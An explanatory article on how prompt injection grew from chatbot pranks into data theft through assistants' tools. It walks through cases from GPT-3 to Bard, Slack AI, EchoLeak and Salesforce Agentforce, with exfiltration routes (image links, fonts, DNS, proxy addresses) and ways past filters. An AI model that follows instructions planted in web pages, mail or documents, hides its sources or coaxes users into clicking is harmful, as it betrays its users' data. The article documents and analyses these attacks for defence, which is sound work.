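# How tool use turned prompt injection into a route to data theft and unauthorized actions

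## What is prompt injection, and what could it do to a chatbot without tools?

Prompt injection is text that reaches a language model and makes it follow instructions its developer or user did not intend. A language model is a program that continues the text it is given, and since about 2020 developers have built translators, chatbots, mail assistants and web-browsing software on these models. An attacker can subvert such software with plain sentences, without a stolen password or programming skill, as long as the model processes them. OWASP, a foundation that publishes guidance on software security, ranks prompt injection first among the attacks that builders of such software should consider.

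How much damage injected instructions can do depends mostly on the software around the model. If a chatbot can only write replies, they can make it write a bad one. The same weakness can do much more harm in an assistant that can open a mailbox and send messages.

### One sequence of tokens

In an application that translates English into French, the developer writes a fixed instruction to translate whatever follows. The application appends the user's text to this instruction and sends the combined text to the model. Newer systems also send the conversation so far, documents the application has looked up, and output from other programs. All the text a model receives at one time is called its context. Software splits the context into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model computes a likely next token, adds it to the end, and repeats the process.

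A language model's computation does not mark some tokens as commands and others as material to process. David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, writes in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that inside the model there are no data or instructions, only the next token. He concluded in December 2025 that developers may never be able to fix the vulnerability completely. The US standards agency NIST (2025) similarly explains that data and instructions reach the model through the same channel, so anyone who can write into the data can write instructions.

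The arrangement fits in one line. Yi, Kiciman and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking and Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models*, write it as

P = Combine(T, C, f(I))

where I is the user's instruction, f(I) is the application's own version of that instruction, C is content from outside, T is the template that holds them, and P is the finished prompt. An attack is a further instruction, M, somewhere inside C. Once the application has done its combining, M sits in P next to f(I), and the model gets P, without the parts.

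Yi and colleagues tested 25 models on malicious instructions planted in emails, news articles, tables and answers about computer code. Every model followed some of them. The attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker gets what he wanted, averaged about 12 percent across the models and reached 31 percent for GPT-4, the most capable one tested. On text tasks, more capable models tended to be more vulnerable, perhaps because they were better at following instructions. The models date from 2023 or earlier, so the percentages are a poor guide to current products. The more useful finding is that planted instructions worked best at the end of the outside content, even though an instruction's position has no bearing on whether its writer had the right to give it. Summarization was the most vulnerable text task, possibly because its prompt template didn't place a user question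 after the document.

Model suppliers have tried to restore a boundary between instructions and data by wrapping each passage of the context in role tags, which label it as the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), the user's message, the model's own earlier output or outside material. The model is supposed to give the system prompt priority over the user's message and treat outside material as information rather than instructions. But the tags are part of the same stream as the text they label. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, built classifiers that estimate, from a model's internal state, which role the model has assigned to a passage. They found that a passage's style, which an attacker can control, affected the assigned role more than its tag did. When outside material was written like a user's request, the model internally treated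 it as one.

### Who writes the text, and who gets hurt

In direct prompt injection, the person using the system types the injected instructions. In indirect prompt injection, a third party places them in content the system will read, such as a web page, an email or a file. David C gives the example of a recruiter whose software uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in his CV telling the model to approve him for interview. He doesn't need access to the recruiter's system, because the software passes the hidden line to the model along with the rest of his CV.

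Prompt injection differs from jailbreaking, in which a user tries to make a model break its own safety rules, for instance to obtain a weapon recipe. Simon Willison, the software developer who named prompt injection, has spent years trying to keep the two apart, and wrote in the title of a post (Willison, 2024) that they "are not the same thing". By his test, quoted in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, an attack is prompt injection only if the application has joined a developer's trusted text to somebody's untrusted text.

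Writers have never agreed on whether jailbreaking is a form of prompt injection. An earlier edition of NIST's taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, classified it as direct prompt injection, which Willison called a misclassification. The 2025 edition has a broader category, "direct prompting attacks", that covers both. The two can overlap, since a user who persuades a company's chatbot to ignore its instructions may also be trying to get past a safety rule.

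The distinction between jailbreaking and prompt injection matters because in a jailbreak the user is the attacker, while in an indirect injection the user is usually the victim. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, complains that developers who confuse the two tend to ignore both, because they think the risk is that a model will embarrass its supplier by giving out a recipe for napalm, which they consider the supplier's problem.

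### The early cases

On 11 September 2022, the data scientist Riley Goodside posted on Twitter a set of demonstrations using GPT-3, a model that OpenAI had released in 2020 and sold to developers as a service. His prompt asked for a French translation of a text that contained an instruction to drop the task and print a taunt instead. GPT-3 printed the taunt, and did so again after Goodside added a warning that the text might contain directions meant to trick the model and an order to translate it regardless.

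Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, named the attack the next day after SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a form runs as a database command. He also proposed sending instructions and data to the model as separate items. A reader pointed out that one OpenAI model already accepted them separately, but attacks placed in the data still worked on it. Four days after the first post, Willison wrote in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (2022) that his amusement had turned to concern. By April 2023 he had added a note to the first post saying that such a separation looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, with existing models.

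The Register's *GPT-3 'prompt injection' attack causes bot bad manners* (2022) credited Goodside with finding the flaw, but he was probably not the first. Jon Cefalu of Preamble, an AI safety startup, wrote in a comment under a blog post by Schneier (2022) that he had discovered it on 3 May and disclosed it privately the same day. That is his own account, but Preamble had also published a paper on the problem shortly before it drew public attention.

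On 15 September, Twitter users took over a GPT-3 bot run by Remoteli.io, a site that lists remote jobs. The bot answered tweets about remote work with cheerful generalities. Users found that if they tweeted about the subject and added an instruction of their own, the bot would follow it publicly. It claimed responsibility for the Challenger space shuttle disaster, Gizmodo reported, and produced threats against the US president. Hundreds of people joined in, according to Ars Technica's *Twitter pranksters derail GPT-3 bot with newly discovered “prompt injection” hack* (2022), and the bot soon shut down.

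Little had changed for this kind of chatbot sixteen months later, as the case of the parcel delivery firm DPD shows. In January 2024 Ashley Beauchamp, a British musician, was looking for a missing parcel. According to Zeus News' *DPD customer service chatbot swears and calls company 'worst delivery firm'* (2024), DPD's customer-service chatbot could neither tell him anything about it nor pass him to a human. He amused himself by asking for a poem about a useless chatbot at a delivery firm, and it wrote one that named DPD. It refused his first request to swear but swore after two more. Futurism's *Employee of the Month* remarks on how little prompting this took. BusinessLIVE (2024) and other outlets reported that DPD blamed an error after a system update and switched off the AI part of the chatbot.

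This was prompt injection by the broad definition, since DPD surely did not intend its chatbot to insult the company. But Beauchamp disguised nothing, and he got the poem just by asking for it. The swearing looks more like the result of a small jailbreak. The case is useful here because it shows a limit on the damage the chatbot could do.

### Why so little came of it

An attack on a chatbot without tools could only change the text it produced, for example by making a translator print a taunt, and usually the only reader was the person who had typed the attack. Willison told Ars Technica in 2022 that the exploit probably does not matter if only the user sees the output, except that the user might share a screenshot.

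A simple chatbot also had little worth stealing. Its context held only the operator's instructions and the user's own words, so only the instructions were new to the user, and these did leak. Willison showed in his first post that an injected request could make GPT-3 print the prompt around it, and Twitter users soon did the same to the Remoteli.io bot. The leaked instructions were to respond with a positive attitude toward remote work and to write as "we".

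A leaked system prompt can matter more than that. Developers put work into these instructions, which Willison expected to become valuable intellectual property, and NIST notes that they may be relevant to security. In January 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger obtained the system prompt of ChatGPT Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent. Willison found it better written than the official documentation. It included rules that would be useful to an attacker, such as when the agent had to ask its user for confirmation and how it should treat instructions on a web page.

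Prompt injection could also embarrass the operator. Beauchamp's post about DPD drew nearly two million views, according to Digital Trends. The Remoteli.io bot's mistakes were public immediately, because the software around the model posted each output to Twitter without human review. The Decoder noted that some of those posts spread false news or broke Twitter's rules. So even in 2022, one of these bots could act in the world, but only by publishing posts, and attackers could make it publish what they liked.

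### How an agent works, and where an outsider gets in

A tool is a function that a model can call, for example to search, read mail, fetch a web page or run code. To call a tool, the model writes the tool's name and inputs in an agreed format, and ordinary software reads that text and runs the tool. An agent is a system in which a model calls tools repeatedly to carry out a task.

Suppose a user asks an agent to find a builder's latest quote in her email and to accept it if it is under $2,000. One pass through the loop goes like this:

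1. The application assembles the context from the system prompt, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request. So far no stranger has contributed a word, assuming the tools come from a supplier she can trust.
2. The model outputs a call to the mail-search tool with the builder's name. The software runs the search.
3. The software adds the messages it found to the context. This is where an outsider's text enters. Anyone who has the user's address could have written one of those messages.
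4. The model runs again on the longer context and outputs a call to the mail-sending tool, with a recipient and a text. The software sends the message. This is where an effect on the world leaves.
5. The software adds a confirmation to the context, and the loop continues until the model outputs a reply to the user in place of another call.

If a stranger's message in the search results contains an instruction, the model chooses its next tool call with both that instruction and the user's request in its context. The stranger can then influence who receives the outgoing email and what it says. The user has typed nothing hostile and may see only the final reply. The mail-sending tool offers no protection by itself, because a well-formed call looks the same whichever instruction led to it. NIST describes the result as an attacker hijacking the agent to perform actions the attacker has specified.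 The first attacks through retrieved content came soon after chatbots got access to web pages.

The usual meaning of "prompt injection" has changed as the danger has changed. In October 2025, Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, explained the term to users of a new browser. He described attackers hiding instructions in websites and emails to trick an agent, possibly into leaking private data, and did not mention users making a bot say silly things. *Prompt injection* (Willison, 2025) reproduces his statement, in which he also calls the problem unsolved.

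For a system with tools, David C suggests estimating the harm by imagining the worst an attacker could do if given the tools directly. For the DPD chatbot, which could not supply a phone number, the worst result is a rude poem. With the mailbox agent's tools, an attacker could do anything that searching and sending her mail makes possible.

An agent's set of tools can also grow without anyone planning it. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting models to tools and data sources from different suppliers, and Willison objects that it encourages users to mix and match them. A user might connect a mail tool from one company and a web-browsing tool from another. Each is reasonable alone, but together they put text from any web page the agent opens into the same context as the user's mail. The suppliers may never have examined that combination.

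## What changed when chatbots began to read web pages, email and plugin results?

In early 2023, Microsoft added a chatbot, Bing Chat, to its search engine. It ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 and searched the web for answers. In Microsoft's Edge browser, it could also read the page the user had open, if the user allowed it. A user could now bring a stranger's text into the model's context just by asking a question, and might never see that text.

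In *Not what you've signed up for*, released in February 2023 and revised that May, Greshake, Endres and colleagues worked out what an attacker could do once chatbots read web pages, email and plugin results. They coined the term "indirect prompt injection".

### The attacker leaves the chat

Earlier work had assumed that the attacker types into the chat himself. In the threat model of Greshake and colleagues, he instead writes instructions into a source that the application is likely to retrieve, and a user's ordinary question then brings them into the context. If the model has tools, the attacker can use them to take actions or send himself information. Even without tools, he can manipulate the user through the model's replies.

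An attacker can publish malicious instructions on a web page and push that page up the search rankings, or leave them in a code library that a programming assistant reads. The attacker can also email them to someone whose assistant reads the mail, which allows a choice of victim and doesn't depend on search rankings. One line of text is enough to make the model fetch longer instructions from an address where the user won't look.

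In the DPD case, the attacker was the user himself, and the bot had no access to anything that mattered. When an assistant follows instructions that an attacker other than the user has put in a web page, email or plugin result, it acts for the attacker with whatever access the user has given it. If it sends an email, the mail service receives a valid request from the user's account and has no reason to refuse it.

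Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when someone who lacks its authority tricks it into using that authority on their behalf. The usual example is a malicious web page that makes a visitor's browser send a command to change the firewall settings on their home router. After the plugin attacks described below, Johann Rehberger applied the term to ChatGPT in *ChatGPT Plugin Exploit Explained*, published on his security blog, Embrace the Red.

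### Six kinds of harm

Greshake and colleagues sorted the possible harms into six classes:

- Information gathering: getting personal data, passwords or conversations out of the user or her systems.
- Fraud: making the assistant pass on scams, such as links to false sign-in pages.
- Malware: sending the user to a malicious download, or making the injected text copy itself from one assistant to another.
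- Intrusion: gaining lasting or remote control of the assistant, or reaching the systems behind it.
- Manipulated content: false summaries, slanted answers, suppressed sources and undisclosed advertising.
- Availability: making the assistant slow or useless.

They tested examples of all six, most of them on Bing Chat. To keep their instructions off the public web, they put them in local web pages, inside comments that a browser does not display. They then opened these pages with Bing Chat in the sidebar.

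The best-known test was an attempt to learn the user's real name. In one session, a researcher playing the user asked about the next day's weather. Bing Chat answered, asked about his plans, and then asked what he did for a living. When he said he was a journalist, it asked whether he wrote under his own name. Once it had a name, it offered him a link to an exclusive website. The link's address contained the name with its letters scrambled, so clicking it would have sent the name to the site's owner. The planted text told the model to be persuasive and avoid suspicion, but the model generated the topics and the flattery itself. The paper suggests that a government could use such an attack to identify journalists or whistleblowers.

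Other planted text made Bing Chat announce that the user had won a gift card, deny that Einstein had won a Nobel Prize, and refuse to use the New York Times as a source. When refusing, it also searched for evidence against the newspaper and misread an article to support its claim. Bing Chat ended the session when a user typed a jailbreak, but it followed similar text from a web page. Microsoft seems to have filtered users' messages and the model's answers, but not the text the model retrieved.

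These attacks needed little access. Bing Chat could search and write links, so the attacker mostly had to persuade the user to act. To test attacks that need a mailbox, the team built its own chat application on GPT-4 and an older OpenAI model, with tools to search, fetch pages, read and send email, look up an address book and keep notes. In one test, an incoming email made the assistant read the address book and send the same email to the user's contacts, whose assistants might do the same. In another, the assistant fetched new instructions from the attacker's server. In a third, it saved the attacker's instructions in its notes and retrieved them in a later session when the user asked about the previous conversation.

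But all the tools in this application were stand-ins that returned prepared content. The application sent no real email, and the instructions that persisted in the notes only made the assistant talk like a pirate. The tests show that a model will make the calls an attacker wants, but they do not show a theft from a working mail product. Hardly any such products existed in early 2023, and the team had built the mock-up before Bing Chat came out.

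A test on GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers, was less successful. Planted comments could affect its suggestions, but the effect was much weaker in larger programs.

### What the paper did not measure

Greshake and colleagues give no success rates. They did not measure how often users' ordinary questions would trigger a planted instruction, vary the attacks systematically, or test whether real users would believe the replies. They also had no access to ChatGPT's plugins or Microsoft's office assistant. They report that their attacks often worked on the first draft, and they left the spelling mistakes in to show this. This is good evidence that the attacks were easy to write, but it does not show how often they would work on real users.

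The team kept its text off the public web, so it also could not show that Bing would retrieve a poisoned page by itself. In a harmless example, the academic Mark Riedl added a line to his profile page, in white letters on a white background, asking Bing to call him a time travel expert. Willison reported in April 2023 that Bing did so when it answered questions about Riedl.

In a benchmark that first appeared in December 2023, Yi and colleagues measured how often language models followed instructions planted in the text they were given. GPT-4 did so in 15 percent of the tests on emails and 28 percent of those on news articles. Instructions related to the user's task, or aimed at a specific malicious result, worked better than ones that only pulled the model off the task, which gives an advantage to an attacker who knows what the victim is likely to ask. The benchmark scored only what the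 model wrote and gave it no access to a mailbox, so these percentages are not rates of theft.

### Plugins give ChatGPT other people's services

OpenAI announced plugins for ChatGPT on 23 March 2023. A plugin lets the model call an outside service as a tool. Twelve companies supplied the first plugins, including Expedia for travel, Slack for workplace messages and Zapier, which links thousands of applications. Willison (2023) wrote that day that plugins made ChatGPT much more interesting as a general-purpose tool.

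OpenAI knew about the danger of prompt injection before it released plugins to the public. According to its *ChatGPT plugins*, testers whom the company had asked to attack the system found that plugins released without safeguards could "perform sophisticated prompt injection, send fraudulent and spam emails" and get around safety restrictions. OpenAI gave these findings as one reason for admitting users gradually.

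OpenAI's precautions mostly addressed each tool separately. Its own web-browsing plugin could fetch pages but not fill in forms. OpenAI said this would reduce some risks without eliminating them. Its code-running plugin had no internet access. A third plugin searched a user's own files, notes and emails, and OpenAI said it had no external effects, so the main risk was to privacy.

ChatGPT put the descriptions and results of all enabled plugins into one context, so text that one plugin read could make the model call another plugin that sends data.

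### An assistant that obeys its incoming mail

On 14 April 2023 Willison published an essay about what injection could do to systems of this kind. His main example was a prototype voice assistant that the developer Justin Alvey had built for his phone. It could search Alvey's email, summarize what it found and send replies he dictated. Alvey had published part of his prompt, including the format in which the model called its tools.

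Willison asked what the assistant would do with an incoming email that contained instructions in this format to forward the most interesting recent messages to an attacker and then delete the evidence. By default, nothing would stop the assistant from complying. He inferred this from the design of Alvey's prototype and did not test it.

The argument is still strong, because a mailbox that accepts messages from strangers also holds years of private correspondence and often password-reset messages from other services. The Bing Chat attack required persuading the user to reveal a name and then click, whereas a mail assistant already has access to private information and a way to send it out.

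For his second example, Willison imagined a user with two plugins, one for email and one he had written that let ChatGPT query the user's database. An attacker could then email instructions for ChatGPT to look up the newest customers and put their details in the address of a harmless-looking link. When Willison typed the request into ChatGPT himself, it ran the query and produced an address containing user data. He left open whether the same request would have worked from inside an email. He was most worried about the growing number of possible plugin combinations.

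He recommended that an assistant show the user each email before sending it, but said this would not be enough, because an attacker can also trick a user into clicking a link. He did not trust filters that catch 95 percent of attacks, because attackers will look for the other 5 percent. Later that month he proposed the Dual LLM pattern, which keeps untrusted text away from the model that controls the tools.

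### One plugin's text triggers another plugin

About a month later, in May 2023, Rehberger demonstrated a working plugin attack in a post whose title also begins *ChatGPT Plugins*. He had ChatGPT open a web page through a browsing plugin, and text on the page made it call the Expedia plugin and search for flights, which the user had not requested. An unwanted flight search would only waste the user's time, but the attack showed that text fetched by one plugin could trigger another.

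The same post showed a web page extracting the user's conversation by making ChatGPT display an image. Rehberger had reported this weakness to OpenAI on 9 April, and OpenAI replied that displaying images was a feature and that it planned no change. OpenAI didn't begin to restrict the leak until December, with what Willison (2023) called a slightly weird fix.

For a more serious demonstration, Rehberger chose a more powerful plugin, Zapier's. Users who connect it can let ChatGPT read their Gmail, Google Drive and Slack messages. On 19 May, Willison (2023) linked to the result and described it as the first working theft of private data through ChatGPT plugins that he had seen.

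Embrace the Red describes an attack that begins when a user asks ChatGPT to open a web page with a browsing plugin called WebPilot. The page contains instructions for the model to fetch the user's latest email through Zapier, summarize it in twenty words, and add the summary to a web address that the attacker controls. The model then opens that address with WebPilot, and the attacker reads the summary in the server's logs. OpenAI had restricted its own browser to fetching pages because that seemed safer than submitting forms. WebPilot came from a different supplier, but in this attack fetching a page was enough to send the summary to the attacker.

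In May 2023, the attack worked only if the victim had both plugins enabled and opened a page containing the malicious instructions, which limited the number of potential victims. But the attacker did not have to own the page. According to Embrace the Red's *Bing Chat*, a user comment or an advertisement was enough to make Microsoft's chatbot send out a summary of the conversation and of the surrounding page, including any passwords on the page. Rehberger reported that flaw on 8 April, and Microsoft told him on 15 June that it had been fixed. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT Plugins Open Security Holes From PDFs, Websites and More* reported that hidden instructions in PDF files could also trigger plugins.

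Zapier responded quickly by requiring the user to confirm such requests while signed in. The sign-in mattered because injected text could lead ChatGPT to open a simple confirmation link without the user.

But Zapier could fix only its own plugin. In June, Rehberger looked through the 445 plugins OpenAI had approved and found 51 that used OAuth, a standard that lets users authorize one service to act on their account at another. Embrace the Red's *Plugin Vulnerabilities* reports that he sampled a few of the 51 and found more that were vulnerable to the same attack. One of them, Chat with Code, had access to a user's account at GitHub, where programmers store their code. A web page could make ChatGPT use the plugin to make all the user's private projects public. Anyone could then read the code, so the attacker needed no secret channel to get it out.

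By then OpenAI had stated in its rules that it would reject plugins that acted without asking the user first, but Chat with Code was in the store anyway. Rehberger had written to OpenAI at least four times about the general problem, with little response, and some plugin developers never answered his emails. He argued that OpenAI should fix the problem once, inside ChatGPT, instead of leaving it to each developer. That seems right, because only OpenAI controlled the point at which text from one plugin could lead to a call to another. OpenAI later removed Chat with Code from the store.

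Rehberger named the attack "cross plugin request forgery", after the browser attack on the home router. A malicious page that makes a browser send a request usually cannot read the response, so the browser attack is mainly dangerous when the request changes something. ChatGPT, however, reads the response and can pass it on. Embrace the Red's *OpenAI Removes the "Chat with Code" Plugin From Store* points out that this puts requests that only retrieve data at risk too.

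### Google connects Bard to Gmail and Drive

ChatGPT's users had to pick and connect their plugins, whereas Google already held the mail and files of many people who used its chatbot, Bard. On 19 September 2023 Google introduced Bard Extensions, which let Bard search a user's Gmail, Docs and Drive. Pinsky (2023), in *Bard can now connect to your Google apps and services*, promised that human reviewers would not see this content and that Google would not use it for advertising or to train Bard. These promises limited what Google would do with the data but did not protect users from a stranger who emailed them malicious instructions for Bard to read.

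Rehberger, working with Joseph Thacker and Kai Greshake, reported an attack to Google the same day. The attack's instructions were in a Google Doc. When a user brought the document into her conversation with Bard, the model copied the first twenty words of the conversation into the address of an image, and her browser sent them out when it loaded the image. Google allowed images only from a list of domains, mostly its own, so Rehberger received the data with a script hosted on one of those domains. Embrace the Red's *Hacking Google Bard* says it took him ten tries to get the wording right.

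Bard's new access to email and documents helped attackers in two ways. Anyone can email a user or share a Google Doc with her without her consent, so an attacker could plant instructions that Bard might retrieve when she searched her files. Conversations also became more valuable to steal, because Bard's answers could now quote her mail and documents. The demonstration extracted only a few words the user had typed, but the same method could have extracted anything in the conversation. Nobody showed it being used to steal a whole mailbox.

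Google confirmed on 19 October that it had fixed the flaw, and Rehberger published it at the start of November. Willison (2023) called it the first reported injection attack on Bard's new access to documents. He wrote that such attacks are inevitable whenever a system combines private data with untrusted input.

That combination also occurs in products without access to email. Google's NotebookLM answers questions about documents that a user uploads, and in December 2023 Rehberger reported to Google that text in one document could make NotebookLM send out figures from another. Embrace the Red's *Bobby Tables but with LLM Apps* adds that an attacker could make it insert invented rows into a table or omit real ones. By the summer of 2024, Willison had listed ChatGPT, Bard, Writer.com, Amazon Q and GitHub Copilot Chat as products with the same kind of leak.

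### Slack AI reads channels the attacker cannot

Slack is a workplace messaging service with public channels that any member can read and private channels for selected members. Slack AI answers an employee's questions by searching all the messages she can access, including those in public channels she has never joined and private channels she belongs to.

In August 2024 PromptArmor, a company that sells monitoring of AI products, published *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection*, which showed how someone could use Slack AI to steal data from a private channel in the same workspace. In the attack, an employee keeps an API key, a password that programs use, in a private channel of her own. The attacker creates a public channel with no other members and posts instructions for Slack AI there. When the employee asks Slack AI for her key, it retrieves both her message and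 the attacker's. It then shows her a false error message with a link for signing in again, and the link's address contains the key. If she clicks the link, her browser sends the key to the attacker.

The attacker never had access to the victim's channel and did not need to know what was in it. The victim would have struggled to work out what had happened, because Slack AI cited only her own private message as its source and the attacker's post did not appear on the first page of search results.

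Slack at first judged the evidence insufficient. It replied on 19 August that all members can search public channels, as intended. The attacker's post was in a public channel, but the key in PromptArmor's attack came from a private one. PromptArmor published the next day, and Slack released a patch within hours. Slack (2024) described the circumstances as very limited, since the attacker needed an account in the same workspace, and said it had no evidence of unauthorized access to customer data.

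The conditions were narrower than in the Zapier attack, and the victim had to click. But private channels are meant to keep information from colleagues who have accounts, so an attack that any colleague can carry out defeats their purpose. On 14 August, Slack AI also began to draw on uploaded files. PromptArmor thought an outsider without an account could now very likely attack by hiding instructions in a PDF that an employee uploads, but it had finished its tests before the change and did not try this.

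| New access | First public attack found | What the attacker gained | Shown by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat reads the page open in the browser (early 2023) | 1 March 2023, Willison's date: hidden text in a web page | The user's name, if she gave it and clicked a link | Greshake and colleagues |
| ChatGPT calls outside services through plugins (23 March 2023) | May 2023: a web page starts a flight search | Control of a second plugin, but no data | *ChatGPT Plugins* |
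| ChatGPT reads Gmail through the Zapier plugin (spring 2023) | 19 May 2023: a web page triggers the mail plugin | A summary of the latest email | Embrace the Red |
| ChatGPT manages GitHub projects through Chat with Code (by June 2023) | June 2023: a web page triggers the code plugin | Private code, made public | Embrace the Red |
| Bard reads Gmail, Docs and Drive (19 September 2023) | Early November 2023: a Google Doc with planted instructions | The opening words of the user's conversation | Embrace the Red |
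| Slack AI searches public and private channels together (by August 2024) | 20 August 2024: a post in a public channel | An API key from a private channel, if the user clicked | PromptArmor |

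## How does private data get out of an assistant?

The thefts from ChatGPT, Bard and Slack AI took the same four steps:

1. The attacker's text enters the assistant's context, for example in a web page, an email or a shared document.
2. The assistant retrieves private data, unless the conversation already contains some.
3. The model, following the attacker's text, puts the data into an outgoing request or message.
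4. The attacker receives that request or message.

If any step fails, the attacker gets nothing. But a developer can hardly prevent the first two without ruining the product. An assistant that answers questions about a mailbox has to read messages from strangers as well as everything else in the mailbox. In Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, Johann Rehberger argues that developers can realistically control only how data gets out, which is why most fixes concentrate on that step.

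The data usually leaves inside a web address, as the email summary did in the Zapier attack. Any program that requests the address sends the data to the attacker's server, even if the server sends nothing back.

### Why an assistant with no "send" tool can leak

*EchoLeak*, a case study of the first attack described below, points out that Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant built into Microsoft's office software, could not send email on its own at the time (Reddy and Gujral, 2025). It still leaked data because the model only had to write text containing a web address, which other software then requested as part of its normal work. A developer who checks the model's list of tools for one that can send data will not find that other software there.

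The best-known way to get data out is through an image that loads automatically, as in the attack on Bard. According to Embrace the Red, Microsoft was the first vendor to fix this problem, followed by the makers of Claude, Bard, GitHub Copilot and ChatGPT. Fonts and other files that a page loads can carry data out in the same way.

A link sends data to the attacker only if the user clicks it, so the attacker has to give the user a reason to click, such as the false sign-in message in the Slack AI attack. The user doesn't have to click anything when a tool fetches pages, because the model makes the request itself, as it did with WebPilot. A search tool can also leak data if the attacker can see the query or if the tool opens an address in the query.

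The attacker can also have the assistant write the data somewhere he can read it. Chat with Code could do this by making private projects public, and later attacks on agents connected to GitHub and to the database service Supabase also put data where the attacker could read it. Email is the most obvious route if the assistant can send it to any address. Even an email to the user herself could leak the data, since her mail program may load an image in it when she opens it.

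Background services are harder to notice. Office software contains programs that make previews or process newly saved files, and some of them request the web addresses they find, which can happen after the user has closed the chat.

The last way out is through the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates a site's name into the numerical address of a server. A program has to look up the name before it can connect to the site, and the lookup eventually reaches a name server that the site's owner can run. If an attacker gets the model to put a customer's name in front of the attacker's own domain name, the attacker can read the customer's name in the lookup, even if the program never loads a page.

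Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, used DNS in SalesBleed, an attack on the Agentforce agents in Salesforce's customer-records software. *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) describes how the attacker enters instructions in a public form for inquiries from potential customers. The form creates a record, and an agent that later processes the record follows the instructions. Zenity's test extracted company names and deal sizes. The attacker needed no account, and nobody had to click anything. Zenity reported the flaws in June 2026, and Salesforce finished fixing them on 18 August.

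Some exits look harmless because of what the tool or message is normally for:

| Product | Exit | Why it is easy to overlook |
|---|---|---|
| Notion 3.0, workspace software with built-in agents | Web search tool | A search seems only to bring information in, but the query goes out |
| Copilot Cowork, Microsoft's agent for office tasks | Messages to the user's own inbox | The user is the only recipient, but opening a message can trigger a request to another server |
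| Salesforce Agentforce (SalesBleed) | DNS lookups | Salesforce had a filter for untrusted links, but the lookups got past it |

Most of these channels carry only a little text at a time. That is enough for a password or an email's subject line, and an attacker who can choose what to take may not need more.

### EchoLeak: an email and an ordinary question

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers an employee's questions by searching their mailbox, files and Teams chats, as well as the organization's internal sites. Outsiders cannot use it, but they can email someone who does. In January 2025 Aim Labs, the research group of the security company Aim Security, reported to Microsoft that one email was enough to steal data through Copilot. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) is the group's own account.

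The email first had to get past a classifier, a program trained to recognize injected instructions and keep them from the model. Aim Labs wrote the instructions as if they were meant for the employee and never mentioned an AI or an assistant, and the classifier let them through. Ravia concedes that such a message is inherently difficult to detect because it could pass for ordinary work mail.

Copilot also had to retrieve the email when the employee was asking about something else. Ravia explains the problem by assuming a common kind of search system, which turns each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and retrieves the passages whose embeddings are closest to that of the question. A short email has one embedding, so only questions on a similar topic will bring it up. The system cuts a long email into pieces and gives each its own embedding, so the email can match questions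 on more topics.

Aim Labs first considered randomly changing characters in copies of the instructions. The model should still understand the copies, but their embeddings might lie far apart. Using one of OpenAI's embedding models, the group found that the similarity between a text and its altered copy could fall to 0.7, on a scale where 1 means the same direction. Two unrelated phrases, one about greeting cards and one about the philosophy of science, scored higher. But the group did not know how Copilot's search worked, so it used a cruder method, repeating the instructions under headings that employees were likely to ask about, such as leave of absence. Ravia reports that this made Copilot retrieve the email for questions on various topics, but gives no success rate.

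Once the email was in the context, its instructions told the model to find the most sensitive information there and put it in a web address. To guard against this, Microsoft had Copilot remove links to outside sites from its answers, but the filter recognized only one way of writing them. Markdown, the notation Copilot uses to format its answers, also allows a writer to put the address on a separate line, and links in that form got through, as did images.

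The user's browser then blocked the images because Microsoft's content security policy listed the only sites from which the page could load them. The list included Microsoft's own services but not the attacker's server. Aim Labs found a SharePoint address that would fetch material from any other server, but only if the user had accepted an invitation to the attacker's site. A Teams address did the same without an invitation. The browser requested the image from Teams, which passed the request, with the stolen data in it, to the attacker.

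The email also contained an instruction never to refer to it, supposedly for compliance reasons, so Copilot did not list it as a source. Reddy and Gujral note that the victim would have seen at most a broken image.

Ravia presents EchoLeak as the first zero-click attack on a major AI application that did concrete damage, and coins the term "LLM scope violation" for cases where an outsider's text makes a model use trusted data. Willison (2025) writes in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* that he had already seen the pattern in a dozen products and saw no need for a new term. He is right about the pattern, but Aim Labs removed most of the conditions on which earlier attacks depended. The victim only had to ask Copilot a question that brought up the email, without opening a particular page, bringing a document into the chat or clicking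 anything.

Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first "real-world" exploit of its kind and describe earlier attacks as largely theoretical. That is hard to reconcile with the demonstrations on ChatGPT and Bard, which also ran on live products. EchoLeak was also a demonstration by researchers, and Reddy and Gujral rely on Aim Labs for the details.

Microsoft began repairs by April 2025, applied the full fix on its own servers in May, and published an advisory on 11 June, when Aim Labs released its research. The flaw scored 9.3 out of 10 on CVSS, the standard severity scale for software flaws, according to The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox*. Microsoft told Fortune (2025) that it had fixed the flaw before any customers were affected and was adding further defenses. Since the stolen data would have passed through Teams, Microsoft could at least look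 for signs of an attack. Aim Labs knew of no victims either, but thought that no customer setting could have prevented an attack.

### A new feature opens another way out

In September or October 2025, Rehberger noticed that Copilot could now show a preview of a web page it had written. The preview removed ordinary images but allowed style sheets, which control a page's appearance and can load a background picture or a font. The content security policy was even looser for fonts than for images. It also varied between the Microsoft applications where Copilot appeared, so a request that the browser blocked in one might succeed in another.

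In Rehberger's demonstration, someone shares a Word document with the victim, who opens Copilot beside it and types a greeting. Following instructions in the document, Copilot searches her mail for a particular message and creates a web page that loads a font from Rehberger's server, with the text of the message in the font's address. The page's preview was supposed to stay closed until the user opened it, but Copilot opened it when Rehberger added a request to do so.

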